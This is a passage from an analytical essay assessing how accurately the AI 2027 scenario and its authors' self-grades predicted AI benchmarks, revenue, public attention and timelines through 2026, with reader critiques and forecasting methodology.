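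The authors were stricter about the race between companies. They had imagined OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but found that the lead among the top American companies was only 0 to 2 months. A reader replied that even this was generous, since different companies led in different areas and the authors hadn't named the leader. *thoughts on ai 2027*, an early critique on LessWrong, had called it "very wrong" to assume a front-runner with rivals three or more months behind, and predicted that researchers changing jobs would keep the companies close. In the scenario, the gaps widen later, once better models help their owners build the next ones, so the critic was right about the starting gap but has not yet been proved right about the trend. The size of the lead matters for the scenario's endings because a company two months ahead has little time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes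 it.

The same reader pointed out an omission in the grade. The scenario gives the impression that a company makes months of progress with a model outsiders can't use, but in early 2026 customers seemed to get the best coding agents about a month after the companies' own staff did. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention this.

The authors may have claimed too much on biology. In the scenario, Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. The authors judged this on track because OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating to High and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a level that requires stricter safeguards. A commenter objected that both companies had used more cautious wording. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High. The commenter added that the underlying studies mostly concerned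 novices, and that there was much less evidence of AI helping with laboratory work or helping experts past crucial obstacles. The ratings fit the prediction but don't confirm it, since a company can take precautions because it can't rule out a danger, without having shown that the danger exists.

### China and public attention

In August 2026, the authors graded two later chapters, judging "Coding Automation" on target and "China Wakes Up" a miss. AI Futures Project had seen no news of China waking up and reasoned that it probably would have heard, though it noted that its members aren't China experts and that some degree of awakening had probably happened there, as elsewhere. It was forgiving in grading the scenario's prediction of the gap between Chinese and American models. It cited a gap of seven months in the update on its blog and four months in the copy on LessWrong, but in both it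 called the scenario's six months basically right.

Public attention to AI, which the authors called their biggest error, caused more argument. They had predicted a rise in a survey measure, but it did not rise. They wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. One reader thought the prediction was wrong in spirit too. The reader wrote that most people had barely noticed a recent AI security incident, and that the authors' impression came from people who follow AI anyway. One author agreed that readers should trust the chosen measure over the team's impressions, but pointed out that the scenario had predicted far less public concern than the situation deserved. The author suggested other measures that had been rising, such as the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic risk.

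Another objection was that public attention doesn't belong in this average, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The author found this persuasive and said that leaving the category out would have made the projected dates earlier. The reader agreed that it should be graded separately. They are right if the purpose is to forecast when powerful AI will arrive. But the scenario also makes predictions about society, and a grader who removes a category after it scores badly should at least report the result with and without it.

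### How the denominator sets the score

Because the scenario is a story, it is also hard to decide what to count. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, wrote in a one-year retrospective that it couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details were right or how close they came, so it listed parallels instead. One was the American military contracting directly with the leading AI company. In the scenario, this contracting grows in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. A list of parallels doesn't show how many details had no match.

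A reader in Hamburg tried to fix this by splitting the scenario into 53 predictions and tracking the status of each, with the evidence for and against it. AI agents gather the evidence, and the reader approves every status change. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The reader counted the first three groups as successes and reported a score of 27 out of 53, or 51%.

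Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody could test yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Also leaving out the 13 emerging ones, so that only predictions with a firm status remain, gives 27 of 31, or 87%. The 51% is clearly too low as a measure of accuracy, because it counts predictions about 2027 as failures before 2027 has happened. The 87% is too high, because a prediction that is running late can stay in the emerging group and not be counted. The reader wrote that most of the capability predictions were behind, yet the table lists only four predictions of any kind as behind.

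The tracker also counts predictions that came true early as successes. These struck its author most, especially Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 does something similar in the story. That gap is still a timing error, though it makes the scenario look too cautious.

Later in 2026 the same reader said the most important prediction still behind schedule was a 1.5x AI research uplift, which had not been publicly proven. METR then published its report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Under the tracker's rules, this would change one of 53 items.

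### Which way the choices leaned

The October post resolved nearly every ambiguity in the scenario's favor. It counted parallel attempts, accepted the newer version of OSWorld and treated a score three points short of the prediction as essentially fulfilling it. The July post was less generous, because it graded halfway through a period that, on Lifland's reading, had six weeks left.

The authors were often harsh with themselves on numbers and more lenient on wording. They compared a high starting score on SWE-bench Verified with a single-attempt result, and they kept public attention in the August average even though it lowered the result. The main exception was dropping the old benchmark predictions in August, which helped the scenario. When judging wording, they credited the spirit of the Slack prediction, left MechaHitler unresolved and read precautionary safety ratings as evidence of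 dangerous capability. Their quantitative grade for 2025 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and their statement that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is probably too generous.

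## What a grade can show about the forecasters

People tend to grade their own forecasts leniently, so a self-grade is trustworthy mainly when others can easily dispute it. AI Futures Project made its February grade easy to dispute by linking to a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, and by publishing the averages it rejected alongside the one it used. A reader who thinks computing power deserves more weight can use the 84% median instead of the headline 65%. AI Futures Project also reported where its predictions failed, including the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified and, in August, the flat public interest in AI.

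This is good evidence that the authors are honest, but weaker evidence that they forecast well. It also covers only the claims that somebody can grade. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the grade told AI Futures Project that benchmark scores and revenue are graded rigorously, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. This gap is large because both of the scenario's endings depend on whether the AIs share their makers' goals.

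### A story has no probabilities to score

Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that of the events they call 70% likely, about 70% happen. The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

The survey whose forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified is an example. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict AI progress in 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. Epoch AI reported median answers of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their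 average is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time.

Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, especially when all three depend on one company's decisions about the same models. But the score shows where the forecasters went wrong and how badly. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent novel threats, and overlooked that a model could also get a higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

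Nobody can score AI 2027 this way, because the story doesn't attach a probability to each event. Treating every sentence as 100% certain would give a 1 for each miss and penalize the authors for confidence they didn't have. The State of AI Report gives itself a hit rate of 48%, which has a similar problem because it could mean that its authors were overconfident or that they picked hard predictions.

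The authors do publish probabilities that can be scored elsewhere. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. More of these forecasts can be scored soon. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Readers could learn more about the authors' judgement from a few years of such forecasts than from a pace multiplier.

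### Sceptics expected much the same for 2025

In October 2025, a LessWrong reader objected to praising the authors for predictions about 2025 that they made early that year. The reader thought even a hardcore sceptic of AI 2027 would probably not have been much further off. Another reader, who more or less accepted the label of sceptic, agreed. This second reader's technical expectations began to differ from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when OpenBrain's Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human research engineers and triples the speed of algorithmic progress.

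The survey supports the objection. Its median answers were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and on RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems (1.1 against 1.13). They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and twenty too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. More importantly, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did only slightly worse than those who expected this later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

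So one could hardly use a year of results to distinguish the two camps. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much the scores matter. It gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

The survey, though, compares the authors with people who see AI much as they do. The AI Digest recruited mostly from its own followers. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. AI Futures Project also helped to write up the results.

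The AI 2027 team predicted revenue clearly more accurately than these like-minded forecasters. The survey's median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The AI 2027 team's figure for its leading company was only about 10% below what OpenAI reached, though the team had a few more months of data. Both groups overestimated public concern about AI.

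Todd compared a wider range of forecasters in October 2026 and found that nearly all had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers were closer, but could still be far off. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Company leaders expected progress too early, and most of what they predicted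 within six months took six to eighteen.

Todd called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but his main evidence was the 70–90% pace from the authors' own August update, so his verdict partly repeats their self-grade. His revenue comparison is a separate check, and it shows the scenario was too cautious. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

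Still, the comparison is some evidence in the authors' favour. Events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, which put them about four and a half months behind it after eighteen months. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it was at 94% by September 2026. But AI progressed quickly throughout this period, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would look accurate. It would take a slow year to test whether the authors can recognise slow progress.

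### Why a chain of likely steps runs early

Readers also raised a problem with how the story was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period through to the ending, then scrapped it all and did it again. If a writer gives every step its most likely duration, the whole story will usually finish too early. A step can save at most the time it was expected to take, but it can run over by much more, so the delays outweigh the time saved.

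Suppose a takeoff needs three steps in a row, each with a median of 8 months. Let the durations follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and sometimes run very long, with a spread (sigma) of 0.5. Each step then takes between about 5 and 13 months two-thirds of the time. Its most likely duration, the mode, is

8 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 6.2 months

A writer who uses the mode three times gets a story that lasts about 19 months. But if the steps are independent, the total has a median of about 26 months and a mode of about 24, and the chance of finishing within 19 months is roughly one in seven. With these invented numbers, a writer who judged every step perfectly should expect the world to move at about 0.7x the pace of the story.

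One reader gave a purer example, an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely image is completely black, but almost every image produced this way is about half white.

The size of the effect depends on how the steps are related. If whatever delays one step delays the others by the same proportion, the three modes add up to the mode of the total, and the median is 24 months. One of the authors also replied that they wanted the whole trajectory to feel plausible and hadn't simply chosen the most likely event each time. A story made only of likely events would have left out the surprises they expected. Their forecasting models deal with the problem more directly by simulating many futures with different values for each input. The AI Futures Project noted that setting every input to its median can give a significantly different date from the median of those simulations.

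This bias matters much more for the takeoff than for the benchmark scores. Predicting a score a few months ahead means extending a measured trend by one step, and the prediction can be too high or too low. The date of superintelligence depends on AI automating coding, then research, then improving itself, and each stage depends on the one before. That chain of stages can't explain the 2025 shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, and a perfect grade for 2025 would not have shown that the later dates were free of the bias.

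### How the authors' own dates moved

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Newspapers took this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

In January, AI Futures Project published a correction, complaining that several articles implied it had been confident about 2027, which it never was. Other articles compared the year it had previously considered most likely with its new median, which exaggerates the delay. Some also attributed the forecast on its website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's estimates.

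The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The authors conceded that they had not displayed their old medians or new modes very prominently. They share some of the blame for the confusion because they kept 2027 in the title after the lead author's median had moved past it.

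Within months, their forecasts moved the other way. The table shows their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The grade had little to do with the April change, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed mainly to time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought that these were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The update cited the 65% grade as supporting evidence, since it implied an Automated Coder in 2028. In August, Kokotajlo attributed one month of the change to the new grade. METR's report on Anthropic then moved everyone's forecasts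 much further. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on one arriving before 2029.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the grade agreed with the team's other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. But the grade is partly an average of scores for the same three quantities, so a jump in Anthropic's revenue would move both the grade and the revenue method. The same few people also chose the inputs for each method. They said they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift estimates.

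The agreement is also fairly loose. The simplified uplift model starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles coding speed. It assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20x speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, while the grade gives mid-2027. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same model gives November 2027. Because the methods are this sensitive to their inputs, their agreement deserves about as much weight as Kokotajlo gave it.

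METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to independent evidence, because METR had access to information the authors lacked. However, the people making and assessing these forecasts form a small group. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who had no part in the report, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post.

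The two main graders also disagree, though they shared a grade and most of the evidence. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, and his 90% date was October 2070, compared with April 2030 for Kokotajlo. When a reader remarked that their forecasts weren't converging, one author agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

### The markers for the end of 2026

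In February, AI Futures Project listed what the scenario implied for the end of 2026, so readers can check the scenario against a list that the authors can't adjust afterwards.

| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research uplift | 1.9x | 1.7x speedup of all AI progress at Anthropic, November | Ahead, if METR is right |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion, September | Passed early |
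| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Roughly on the scenario's trend by mid-2026 | Open |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | 3 hours in April, about 6 expected by December | Far behind |

The November uplift figure of 1.7x could imply faster algorithmic progress than the scenario's 1.9x, because the scenario's figure covers only progress from better algorithms, while the November figure covers all progress, including what comes from using more chips. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, for example, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to speed up the total by 1.7x.

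Valuation is harder to grade. The scenario had a company worth $1 trillion by April 2026, so staying on schedule means growing two and a half times in eight months. Grading may soon get easier. Cotra mentions that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. A listing would give the company a daily market price, where it now has only the valuations set at occasional funding rounds.

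The time horizon is the clearest miss. Three working weeks is 120 hours, twenty times the six hours Todd thought AI was on track to reach by the end of the year. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, AI would need another 17 months to reach 120 hours. Yet in February the authors had scored this measure at 1.04x, almost exactly on pace. Both results can be true because the curve they used stays low at first and then rises sharply, so it was easy to match early. METR may also struggle to measure very long horizons, as the authors warned then.

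By August the authors had started to trust time horizons less and coding uplift more. They argued that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, while the uplift it implies is much less uncertain. Their reasoning is sensible and predates the November evidence that made uplift look good. But the change favours the measure that is now ahead over the one that is far behind, so the year-end grade should report both measures at their February weights.

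Since August, the closest thing to a new grade has been the November update's finding that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. People drew different conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it was right to shorten timelines but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, given what the companies were already saying.

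Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made the more basic objection that METR studied only how far AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that this automation will happen but doubt the next step, because an AI that is excellent at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. Hitting the uplift marker would count against anyone who thought AI would barely speed up research by now, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about that next step. In February the authors guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027. That guess has held up, since in November their estimates of the chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.
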